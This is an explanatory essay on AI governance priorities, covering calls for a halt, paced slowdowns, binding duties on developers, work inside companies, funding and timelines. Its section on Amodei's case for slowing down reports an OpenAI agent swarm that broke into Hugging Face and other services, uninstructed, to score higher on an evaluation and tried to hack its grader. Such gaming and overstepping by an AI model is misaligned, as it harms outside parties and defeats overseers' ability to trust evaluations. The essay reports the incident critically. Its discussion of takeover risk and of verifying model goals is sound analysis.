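# Disagreement among AI governance practitioners about which interventions matter most, and its effect on priorities

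## What AI governance practitioners have to choose between

AI governance is the set of laws, norms, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Many people who work on it want above all to prevent severe harm from systems far more capable than today's, but they disagree about which interventions should come first when deciding where to put additional money and staff. An intervention is a specific action meant to change how AI development goes, such as a law, an audit scheme or a campaign. Some practitioners want to stop development, while others want to regulate it, work inside the companies that do it, keep one country ahead of its rivals, or prepare society for the results.

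Three dangers come up repeatedly in AI governance. The first is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes. The second is an AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting control. The third is a war that grows out of competition over AI. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a study for the think tank IAPS, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues rate nine broad strategies by how well each would deal with these dangers and how feasible it looks.

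### Who the practitioners are, and what they are short of

AI governance practitioners are the researchers, policy staff, funders, advocates, officials and company employees concerned with advanced AI. The term excludes compliance officers at firms that only use AI. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 45 organisations doing non-technical work on AI safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy, and puts their combined staff at 489 full-time equivalents. The European AI Office is the largest, with 50. It and the British and American government institutes that test AI models account for 85 of the total, while groups in the advocacy category, such as Pause AI and ControlAI, account for 79.

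Much of this count is guesswork. McAleese had to estimate what share of each organisation's staff worked on AI safety, and a researcher at one Cambridge centre, which was counted as 25 people, replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader objected that the count misses people, many of them in academia, whose employers do not call themselves AI safety organisations, and suggested checking Chinese research institutes for more. The non-technical list also includes OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not Anthropic. The count supports little more precision than "several hundred people in 2025".

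Money was the obvious constraint, but it has become less scarce. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give roughly $1.85 billion in total this year, though some of that money is listed twice. More may follow, as Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and the founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026).

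Funders lack people to spend their money well. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main limit and expects to keep rejecting proposals it considers good. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) estimated that one new grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. The foundation had already closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend time creating new organisations. Commenters were sceptical. One named five groups that could each absorb another $10 million, and asked why more staff were needed to fund them. Muehlhauser answered that a group can be doing good work and still fall below the foundation's bar for expected return, or be waiting in a queue. Whether or not the foundation needs more staff, the bar and the queue are both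 ways of choosing which groups to fund.

Political attention is even scarcer, and it is unevenly spread. In the United States, state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills while federal policy moved toward deregulation, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The director of the federal centre that tests new models stepped down in July after three months in the post, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An advocacy group with one policy team has to decide whether to focus it on the states, where bills are passing, or on the federal government, which may matter more but is less receptive.

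Practitioners would have to choose between interventions even with unlimited staff, because some interventions get in the way of others. In *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, a 2024 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Katzke and Bullock point out that a measure may support one overall plan and hinder another. Delaney and colleagues give the example of widening the American lead over China, which looks valuable under some strategies but much less so under those that try to preserve a balance of power between states. Better cybersecurity at AI companies, however, is desirable under almost all strategies. Funders face the same problem with individual grants. Manifund records that in 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and others, asked a panel of nine outside participants for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed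 grants, because people disagreed about whether such grants would do more good than harm.

### The available interventions

LawAI's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, sorts the options by who the key actors are, what levers each has, and how others could influence their use of those levers. A simpler classification uses only the actor each intervention tries to influence.

Most lists put companies first, particularly frontier developers, which train the most capable models. Outsiders can audit these companies, publish scorecards of their safety practices or support their whistleblowers. Insiders can tighten security or monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work. The research centre GovAI, for instance, has developed frameworks for third-party compliance reviews.

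National governments can require companies to do things they would not do voluntarily. Proposals include licensing, liability laws, certification of data centres, limits on the speed of development, and public testing institutes. Governments can also act without regulating anyone. The state actions listed in Stein-Perlman (2023) include funding research, building up military and cyber capabilities, sharing information and setting standards.

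States can sign treaties, agree on shared limits, or run joint research centres. Agreements need some way to check that the other side complies, so part of this work is engineering. Some strategists take a less cooperative approach and want states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that would upset the balance of power.

Campaigners and educators address the public, hoping that voters will influence politicians. Convergence Analysis suggests that raising awareness may serve several plans at once, which makes it attractive to people who have not chosen one.

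Practitioners who work on society's defences assume that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever happens upstream, and try to limit the damage. Their work includes protection against engineered pathogens and cyberattacks. Coefficient Giving raised its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

More than one of these actors can often pursue the same aim. A developer may hire outside auditors voluntarily, a legislature may require them, and a treaty may oblige every signatory to require them. Practitioners who all say they favour audits can therefore spend their careers on quite different work.

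### The terms of the debate

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defined an intermediate goal as one more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. An example is "make independent audits mandatory", which many different bills could serve.

A theory of victory is a high-level account of how humanity could get through the development of advanced AI with good and lasting results. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a concrete example. It proposes first building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means of restricting dangerous AI across borders, and later using it for an internationally coordinated halt. Convergence Analysis sets a stricter standard than most. It wants a theory of victory to describe an end state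 and a plausible route to it, and to hold up across a range of possible futures.

A person's timelines are a probability distribution over when AI will reach some stated level. Someone might put 20 per cent on arrival within three years, 50 per cent on arrival within ten, and the other 50 per cent on later or never. The level is often transformative AI, AI powerful enough to change civilisation drastically, but people set that threshold differently, so two people who give the same dates can be predicting different things.

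Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular scenario comes about, regardless of how likely that scenario is. A five-year programme to train government inspectors has high leverage if transformative AI is fifteen years away, but almost none if it is two years away. Coefficient Giving hedges by having one team plan only for arrival within the next few years, while its other teams plan for a range of timelines.

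Neglectedness is how little effort others are putting into a problem. According to Manifund, for example, the Astralis Foundation funds AI safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China, because it considers such work neglected.

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger one. For example, a policy analyst might oppose a treaty only because a country could train a forbidden model in secret. Whether inspectors could detect the training is then a crux for that analyst, but not for a colleague who opposes the treaty because it would delay new medicines.

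### Four sources of disagreement

Practitioners who rank interventions differently may disagree about which harm is worst. For example, someone who fears an AI takeover may welcome a single, tightly guarded national AI project, while someone more worried about a small group using AI to seize power will see that project as what such a group would need.

They may disagree about when advanced AI arrives, and so about which measures can be ready in time.

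Practitioners may also disagree about which actors they can influence. A former official who thinks legislators respond to patient briefing will fund different organisations from one who thinks they respond only to angry voters, even if the two agree on everything about the technology.

Finally, practitioners may disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Convergence Analysis insists on a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe from AI stays negligible for hundreds or thousands of years, arguing that any lasting risk eventually leads to catastrophe. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century is about 37 per cent. Others would accept continuing risk, and manage it as it arises, in exchange for earlier benefits.

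It matters which of these is behind a disagreement, because evidence can settle a dispute about dates but not, by itself, one about values. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) includes an argument that more of the disagreement is factual than it appears. The argument is that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put other aims ahead of preventing one must think it implausible. This inference seems hasty, because a researcher might find takeover plausible and still work on harms to people alive today, either from a sense of duty to them or because so many others already work on takeover. Facts and values also come mixed together. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) treats accounts of AI risk as narratives that carry assumptions about what is dangerous and can narrow the options policymakers consider.

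### An invented example

Ruth and Tomas and all their numbers are invented. Both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent if nobody does anything more. Both think that a transparency law in one US state, requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, would cut the risk to 9 per cent, and that an international treaty would cut it to 5 per cent. Either measure would work only if it were in force before transformative AI arrives. The law would take one year and the treaty eight. Their team can work on only one of the two, and would add 20 percentage points to the law's chance of passing or 10 to the treaty's chance of being concluded.

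The value of each project is how much it raises a measure's chance of success, times the risk the measure removes, times the probability that transformative AI arrives after the measure takes effect.

| | Probability of arrival after year 1 | Probability of arrival after year 8 | Risk removed by working on the law | Risk removed by working on the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 95% | 20% | 0.19 points | 0.10 points |
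| Tomas | 99% | 80% | 0.20 points | 0.40 points |

Ruth should work on the law and Tomas on the treaty, only because their timelines differ. They agree about the size of the risk, what each measure would achieve and their own influence, so they agree on leverage in every scenario. The ranking of the two measures reverses when the probability of arrival after year 8 passes roughly 40 per cent.

Ruth's position depends on how long negotiators need. If they could finish in three years, and she put the chance of arrival after that at 60 per cent, she would value treaty work at 0.30 points and change sides.

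Short timelines do not always favour the quick and modest measure, though. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three strategies under different assumptions. A global moratorium is the least achievable of the three, but it becomes potentially necessary when timelines are extremely short or when AI systems prove very hard to align with human intentions. In the example, a third colleague might share Ruth's dates but think that a transparency law removes no risk at all, and would therefore prefer even a slim chance of a treaty.

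### What each kind of evidence can show

Arguments and models show what follows from a set of assumptions and which assumption matters most to the conclusion. They cannot show that the assumptions are true, and the Ruth and Tomas table would look just as tidy if its numbers were wrong. One remedy is to test a proposal against many futures instead of one forecast. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends this, arguing that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably. For example, CFG's *AI Preparedness* identifies twenty policy options for Europe that perform well across five scenarios. The quality of such a result depends on the choice of scenarios. The method also favours options that few people object to, so it seldom selects the ones practitioners disagree about.

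Surveys can show which goals divide respondents and which do not. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent a questionnaire to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, what their theory of victory was, and when they expected transformative AI. Such a survey provides little evidence about people the organisers did not know to ask, and even less about why respondents answered as they did. A Delphi study goes further by having experts answer in several rounds, see each other's anonymous answers, and revise their own if they wish. If they still differ at the end, they probably weren't disagreeing because they were unaware of each other's views. Experts who converge may have been persuaded, or may merely have conformed.

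Interviews and structured exchanges are better at finding out why people hold their views. An interviewer can ask what would change someone's mind, and two opponents who work through a question together can test whether their supposed crux is one. However, few people take part, and those who do tend to be willing to talk to their opponents.

Records of funding and lobbying are useful because they show where people committed money and effort. If a foundation calls treaties vital but spends nothing on them, it may consider other work more important. But grants also reflect who applied and how much time the staff had, and lobbying reflects what a legislature might pass as much as what the lobbyists most want. The records are also incomplete. Manifund found that Coefficient's public grants database omits the $160 million award to the research organisation Resolution, the foundation's largest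 ever for AI safety. Published research is incomplete too, because much of the field's writing never appears in public. The LawAI review estimates that it captured at best about 70 per cent of the work on many of its questions.

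## Arguments for stopping or slowing AI development first

Among practitioners who want to slow AI first, some want an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every mental task, until somebody can show that building it is safe. Others want companies and governments to slow development enough for safety work to keep up. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slower pace within a few days of one another in September 2026, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

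### The case for a halt

MIRI's argument for a halt begins with how developers make AI models. They train a model until its behaviour passes their tests, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and nobody can yet look inside the model to confirm what its goals are. A system far more capable than people might therefore pursue goals that nobody chose and resist attempts to correct it. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but an AI takeover would leave no chance to try again. MIRI concludes that no company, however careful, should build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

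The campaign group ControlAI has proposed blocking superintelligence for twenty years. Pause AI, another campaign group, asks governments to stop the training of the most powerful general systems until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control.

Enforcement would depend on controlling computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which fill large buildings that use a lot of electricity. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would cap the computation used to train a model, track the chips, and verify what their owners use them for. They would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or that would make the caps impossible to check. Existing AI products would stay in use.

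The threat of force backs the inspections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Enforcing a halt this way means accepting some added risk of war in return for a lower risk of AI takeover.

Stopping or slowing AI development would give researchers time to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, without rushing to keep up with competitors. Yudkowsky doubts that today's researchers could solve alignment even then, and has suggested using the time to make people more intelligent first, which could take decades.

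The case for a halt would fail if researchers found a way to verify a model's aims that kept working as models grew more capable, because the halt is meant to give them time to find one. Progress in training methods could also undermine the case. Companies can improve their algorithms on small models, and if a modest cluster of chips became enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors who count chips would miss it. MIRI's drafters concede that such advances could weaken their proposed treaty and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

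*Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) is a quickly written list of points on which Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, differs from her colleagues. She thinks they worry too much about stopping AI by mistake, and that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure nobody stops AI too much. She also thinks that a halt would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time, and that involving the public is not very dangerous.

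Grace first argues that too much regulation would do minuscule harm compared with too little, and that badly designed rules will mostly slow things down by accident, which she considers the same small harm. She is responding to people around her who think it sophisticated to fear over-regulation and insist on exactly the right rules. Her comparison holds if dangerous AI is near and takeover is a serious possibility. Her argument about badly designed rules is weaker, because such rules might also push development into a country with no rules or leave it to one protected national company, and either outcome could be worse than delay.

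### The case for a limited slowdown

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to continue, but more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons why he came round to this view.

One argument concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. Amodei thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic had reported that its Claude models accounted for more than 80 per cent of the contributions to its code, according to Quartz (2026). In a survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. These figures measure output, and writing four times as much code need not mean making discoveries four times as fast.

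His other reason is an incident at OpenAI. A swarm of 700 of the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei writes that agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks such a swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

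Amodei proposes three steps, which need not come in strict order. In the first, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, from organisations such as the testing group METR, the same continuing access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Some banks already have a similar arrangement, with government supervisors working on their premises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.

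Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Evaluators are central to the plan because no company wants to slow down while its rivals secretly carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Every company may prefer that all of them slow down, yet each gains by racing, whatever the others do. An evaluator who can confirm that a rival has slowed removes one reason to race. But an evaluator in San Francisco cannot inspect a data centre in China, and one who discovers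 a broken promise can only report it unless a law provides a penalty.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely, and would pace progress at the frontier. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators by then. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants courts to keep holding companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

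Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to study the models they now have. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different reason for slowing down. He told a podcast that the industry may have to pace development so that society can "harden" around new capabilities, Axios reports.

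The botnet forecast partly tests Amodei's view. If models become much more capable by September 2027 and developers keep swarms of agents under control without slowing down, he will have overstated the urgency. His plan could also fail if two years of study left researchers no better at telling a trustworthy model from one that merely behaves well when watched. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people can build AI safely. But the company would be making that judgment about its own work, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

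### What the two camps share, and where they part

Supporters of a halt and of a slowdown both think that AI capabilities are outrunning people's ability to control them, that commercial competition makes this worse, and that one company cannot solve the problem alone. Either policy would also require ways to verify what companies and states are doing. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers signed a letter saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools (Fortune, 2026).

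MIRI's Off Switch would consist of much the same tools, so an engineer who wants a halt and one who wants a slowdown could work together on chip monitoring for years. Some of the letter's signatories sound closer to MIRI than to Amodei. Axios quotes one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said human survival depends on a coordinated slowdown.

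The main disagreement is over whether careful developers can make superintelligence safe by continuing along the present path. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes this as the view that "operational excellence" and moderate caution are enough. He considers even the standards that Anthropic wants its rivals to copy woefully inadequate. An extra year or two is very valuable if Amodei is right, but only postpones the disaster if MIRI is right.

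This difference changes who bears the burden of proof. Under a halt, developers may not proceed until someone shows that doing so is safe, whereas Amodei's plan has them proceed more slowly and hold a model back when they or the evaluators find a problem.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. If China signed a treaty that inspectors could verify perfectly, only his first reason would be resolved, so he could consistently refuse to sign. MIRI would sign at once. The dispute is therefore largely about whether alignment is solvable soon, although it appears to be about China.

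### Rivals who do not slow down

The most common objection to any slowdown is that less careful developers will catch up. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, saying that one company stopping alone would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation needed. According to Quartz, Anthropic said a credible slowdown would require several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped.

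A treaty addresses the objection because it binds the rivals too, but only once they have signed it. Until then, supporters of a halt need to explain why anyone should stop first.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, describes how one company could pause on its own in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against such pauses. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capability research as well. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if no other company follows. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a shared definition, and can adapt it later to what others do.

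This plan is appealing because it limits how much of its lead a company could lose. A company six months ahead that paused for two months would still be about four months ahead if no one else paused. OpenAI has already shown that a short pause is possible, since Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training.

Irving also disputes the idea that a company would more readily make a conditional promise, to pause once others do. Such a promise obliges it to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' behaviour, and companies seldom act on such evidence. But his own plan has a similar difficulty, because the paused company has to decide whether its rivals have followed. It would be hard to tell a rival that has stopped from one that announces a pause while training in secret. Embedded evaluators would help with this, so Irving's proposal and Amodei's first step fit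 together well.

To restrain China, Amodei relies on other measures, including export controls on chips. According to Mowshowitz, he also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. A slowdown could last at most as long as that lead, and less if Chinese developers copied published methods or stole a finished model in the meantime. LawAI suggests using "trade throttling" to bring China into a deal, which would treat its cooperation as something to bargain for.

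### Unused chips and the difficulty of restarting

Another objection is that a pause could end in a sudden jump. A treaty might freeze the size of the largest permitted training run while factories go on making chips. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, developers could train with eight times as much computing power as soon as a three-year freeze ended. Researchers call this unused capacity a hardware overhang. Without the pause, the same growth would have come in three smaller steps, with a chance to notice problems after each.

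*Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace's 2022 essay for AI Impacts, lists several related objections to slowing down. Faster work now might make progress smoother or force it to be slower later. Safety research might also go best just before dangerous systems arrive, in which case the ideal strategy would be to get as close to them as possible and then stop.

Regulators could prevent the jump by raising the cap gradually. They could also limit chip production, and a slowdown would leave less capacity unused than a halt. These replies work if the pause ends in an orderly way, but not if the treaty collapses because a government has broken it, since nobody could then raise the cap gradually. The overhang is therefore more of a problem for a long, strict halt than for a slowdown of a year or two.

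Amodei has in effect accepted the argument about timing. He thinks 2023 was too early to slow down, but that the models of 2026 are worth slowing down to study. MIRI replies that nobody knows how close the danger point is, so developers who try to stop just short of it may pass it.

A different worry is that AI development would never restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on rising investment and Moore's law, the long-run growth in the computing power that a given sum buys. Investment depends on momentum, and investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little funding in which only Moore's law continued. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate existential risk.

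Grace finds this fear baffling. She compares it to someone on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it, and she sees no reason to think the present generation is much more capable of acting than later ones.

Wolajacy's premises support a long delay better than a permanent one. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in twenty years. It would then be easier to find investors than to stop them. The argument also partly conflicts with the fear of an overhang. A critic can hold both objections only in weakened form, because fewer chips accumulate during the pause if investment dries up, and restarting is easy if chips do accumulate.

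Politics could make a halt permanent even if markets did not. An agency with the power to inspect every large data centre in the world might keep operating after it was no longer needed, or a government might take control of it and use it against opponents. Grace's reply depends on later generations being free to change their minds, so a treaty's drafters would need to specify how it would end, who would decide, and on what evidence.

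### Whether campaigning for a halt wastes effort

Some practitioners think a halt is unachievable and that asking for one uses up goodwill needed for smaller measures. A legislator who has dismissed a group's demand for a ban may not listen when the same group asks for audits. Grace's 2022 essay includes a blunt version of the objection, which is that it is practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone any real fraction of humanity.

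The pseudonymous robo (2024), in *robo's Shortform*, argued that this view of public opinion would leave the field unprepared. Before transformative AI arrives, 40 per cent of the public may come to believe that AI really could take over, perhaps because people are losing their jobs month after month. Governments could then do a great deal, but almost nobody on the forum was writing about what they should do. On this reasoning, it is worth drafting a treaty that has no chance today if an opportunity might appear suddenly, because drafting takes time. The 40 per cent figure is a guess, and robo called the post a lukewarm take from the gut.

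The field has long been reluctant to involve the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that researchers, executives and policymakers have largely discussed AI safety behind closed doors, for strategic reasons that seemed good to them. Grace says some of her colleagues fear that rousing the public would have wildly unpredictable results, and she thinks the danger is exaggerated. Her view makes mass campaigns a more attractive use of money, while theirs favours private briefings.

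Campaigns with different demands may also help each other. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an interviewee drawing on the climate movement argues that street protests, shareholder activism and electoral work can coexist because everyone involved wants to slow and then reverse global warming. Supporters of a halt and of a slowdown similarly agree that AI development should be slower, but they disagree about whether it should stop. Their alliance would come under strain as soon as a government offered a modest limit on the pace of development. Amodei could call that a success, while MIRI would have to decide whether the limit made a full halt more likely or gave politicians an excuse to do nothing further.

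### The cost of delay

Matthew Barnett opposes slowing AI development even if it would work. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues for speeding AI up, largely because it would bring billions of people alive today faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, tend to reply that a few years' delay hardly matters next to billions of years of possible life. Barnett answers that people almost never demand such reasoning outside debates about AI.

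Amodei takes this seriously too. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Supporters of a slowdown therefore have to show that the benefits of extra time outweigh the harm of delay. A rough calculation suggests when they would, even counting only people alive today.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. A takeover that killed everyone would mean about 8 billion. A one-year delay would therefore prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the chance of such a takeover by roughly 0.4 percentage points. A two-year delay would have to lower it by about 0.75 points, and a twenty-year halt by 7.5 points.

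Someone who puts the total risk at 10 per cent, as Ruth and Tomas did, could easily justify a two-year slowdown on these numbers. To justify a twenty-year halt, they would have to believe that it removed three quarters of the risk. Someone who thinks takeover is close to certain if development continues, as Yudkowsky does, would find the longer halt clearly justified. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, and counting the prosperity that Barnett expects would weaken it.

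Barnett's rejection of a slowdown thus depends on his view of the facts as well as his values, because a delay can't reduce the risk by much if the risk is small to begin with. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he listed ideas that make him more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation than most effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

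The calculation probably overstates the harm of a halt, because MIRI's treaty would let hospitals and laboratories keep using existing AI. It should count only the deaths that more advanced systems would prevent and existing ones cannot. The assumption that AI would prevent half of all deaths is also a guess. If the true share were a tenth, a twenty-year halt would break even at 1.5 points.

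## Arguments for governing AI while development continues

Many practitioners would let companies keep building more capable AI, at least for now, and want to fix other problems first. They take five main positions, and few hold only one. Amodei, for instance, wants legislation, runs a company that tries to set an example for its rivals, and supports export controls against China.

### Binding duties on frontier developers

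The largest developers now ask for laws that would bind them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asks Congress for mandatory requirements that depend on what a model can do. These requirements would include common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports, and shared measures of how much AI research is done by AI.

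Supporters expect such duties to alert officials to a danger while they can still act on it. A developer has to test a model before releasing it, an assessor with no stake in the result checks the tests, and the developer has to tell officials when something goes wrong. The strongest reason to prefer a law to a promise is that a law applies equally to every frontier developer, so none of them loses ground by being careful. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

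Lehane also wants developers to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during training or testing. In July, OpenAI's models broke into four services besides Hugging Face, and a month later the public still did not know which ones, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Lehane's rule would have entitled the owners of those services to prompt written notice.

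Some people who share the fear of advanced AI distrust regulation as the remedy. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's American AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that regulation might lock society into a bad arrangement and so bring about the outcome its supporters fear. For example, a legislature might write a rule based on how companies train models today, and the rule might stay in force after those methods change. *Radical Optionality* offers an answer to this objection. Governments would build strong regulators now, with flexible powers and a right to information, and leave most of the detailed rules until they know more. The burden on companies would be negligible, and taxpayers would bear most of the cost. This addresses the problem of premature rules, but a powerful agency can also make mistakes, and it may be harder to get rid of than a bad rule.

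A more practical difficulty is deciding when a model has become dangerous. Anthropic has tried to do this since 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to set levels of capability. Anthropic (2026) admits that these levels were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

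A regulator would face the same problem with less knowledge of the models. It could avoid the problem by relying on duties that need no threshold, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents. OpenAI (2026) has already published such a framework to match Californian and European requirements. But the duties that are easiest to enforce are also the least likely to stop a dangerous model, because a developer can publish an honest account of a serious risk and still release the model.

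Critics also suspect large companies of wanting rules that only large companies can afford. Lehane replies that the requirements should apply only to the few laboratories at the frontier, not to start-ups or most open models, whose files anyone can download. OpenAI now supports some Californian bills that it previously declined to endorse, and Lehane attributes the change to the recent jump in capabilities. A sceptic could attribute it to the prospect of stricter rules. OpenAI's response to a bill that let officials block its releases would be better evidence of its motives than its support for audits.

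### Work inside companies

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that July, he compared AI safety with a campaign in which advocates funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food companies to sell only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters might be enough to win a pledge, and Karnofsky guesses companies have kept about half their pledges, perhaps more. A law would have done more for the hens, but advocates would have had to fight over every line of it.

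The campaign worked because the change was cheap. Karnofsky thinks AI companies could take many cheap precautions too, if somebody worked out what they were. Staff at a leading company could develop a precaution and show that the company can adopt it without falling behind, which would leave rivals with little excuse for not copying it. He says the goal is to make the situation better rather than make it good, and he sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy.

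There is some evidence that other companies and legislators copy one company's framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months, and 11 companies have now done so, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union then drew on these frameworks for their rules, so an employee who helped write the first framework may have influenced more law than most lobbyists.

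The usual objection to a safety-minded AI company is that it still has to race, and so makes everyone else race harder. Karnofsky rejects the assumption that the others are racing reluctantly. He said in 2025 that too many people in AI had no wish to slow down, and that they would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal as a better chance of winning. If everyone who shared his fears left the industry, he expected only a slight slowing. His claim became harder to believe after September 2026, when the leaders of OpenAI and xAI joined Amodei in calling for a slower pace, though they may not mean it. Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic's president, and told Wiblin that he is not a neutral party.

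Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic a few months later, to help design the written account of how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) goes through the objections to his decision. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He does not regard the question as decisive, because someone can do good work inside a harmful institution.

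Carlsmith has less of an answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI safety. If they all work in one place, they may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise their employer. He calls this a real concern and says he is mostly "biting the bullet". To protect his independence, he agreed with Anthropic that he needs its approval only for public writing about his work there. He also plans to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably.

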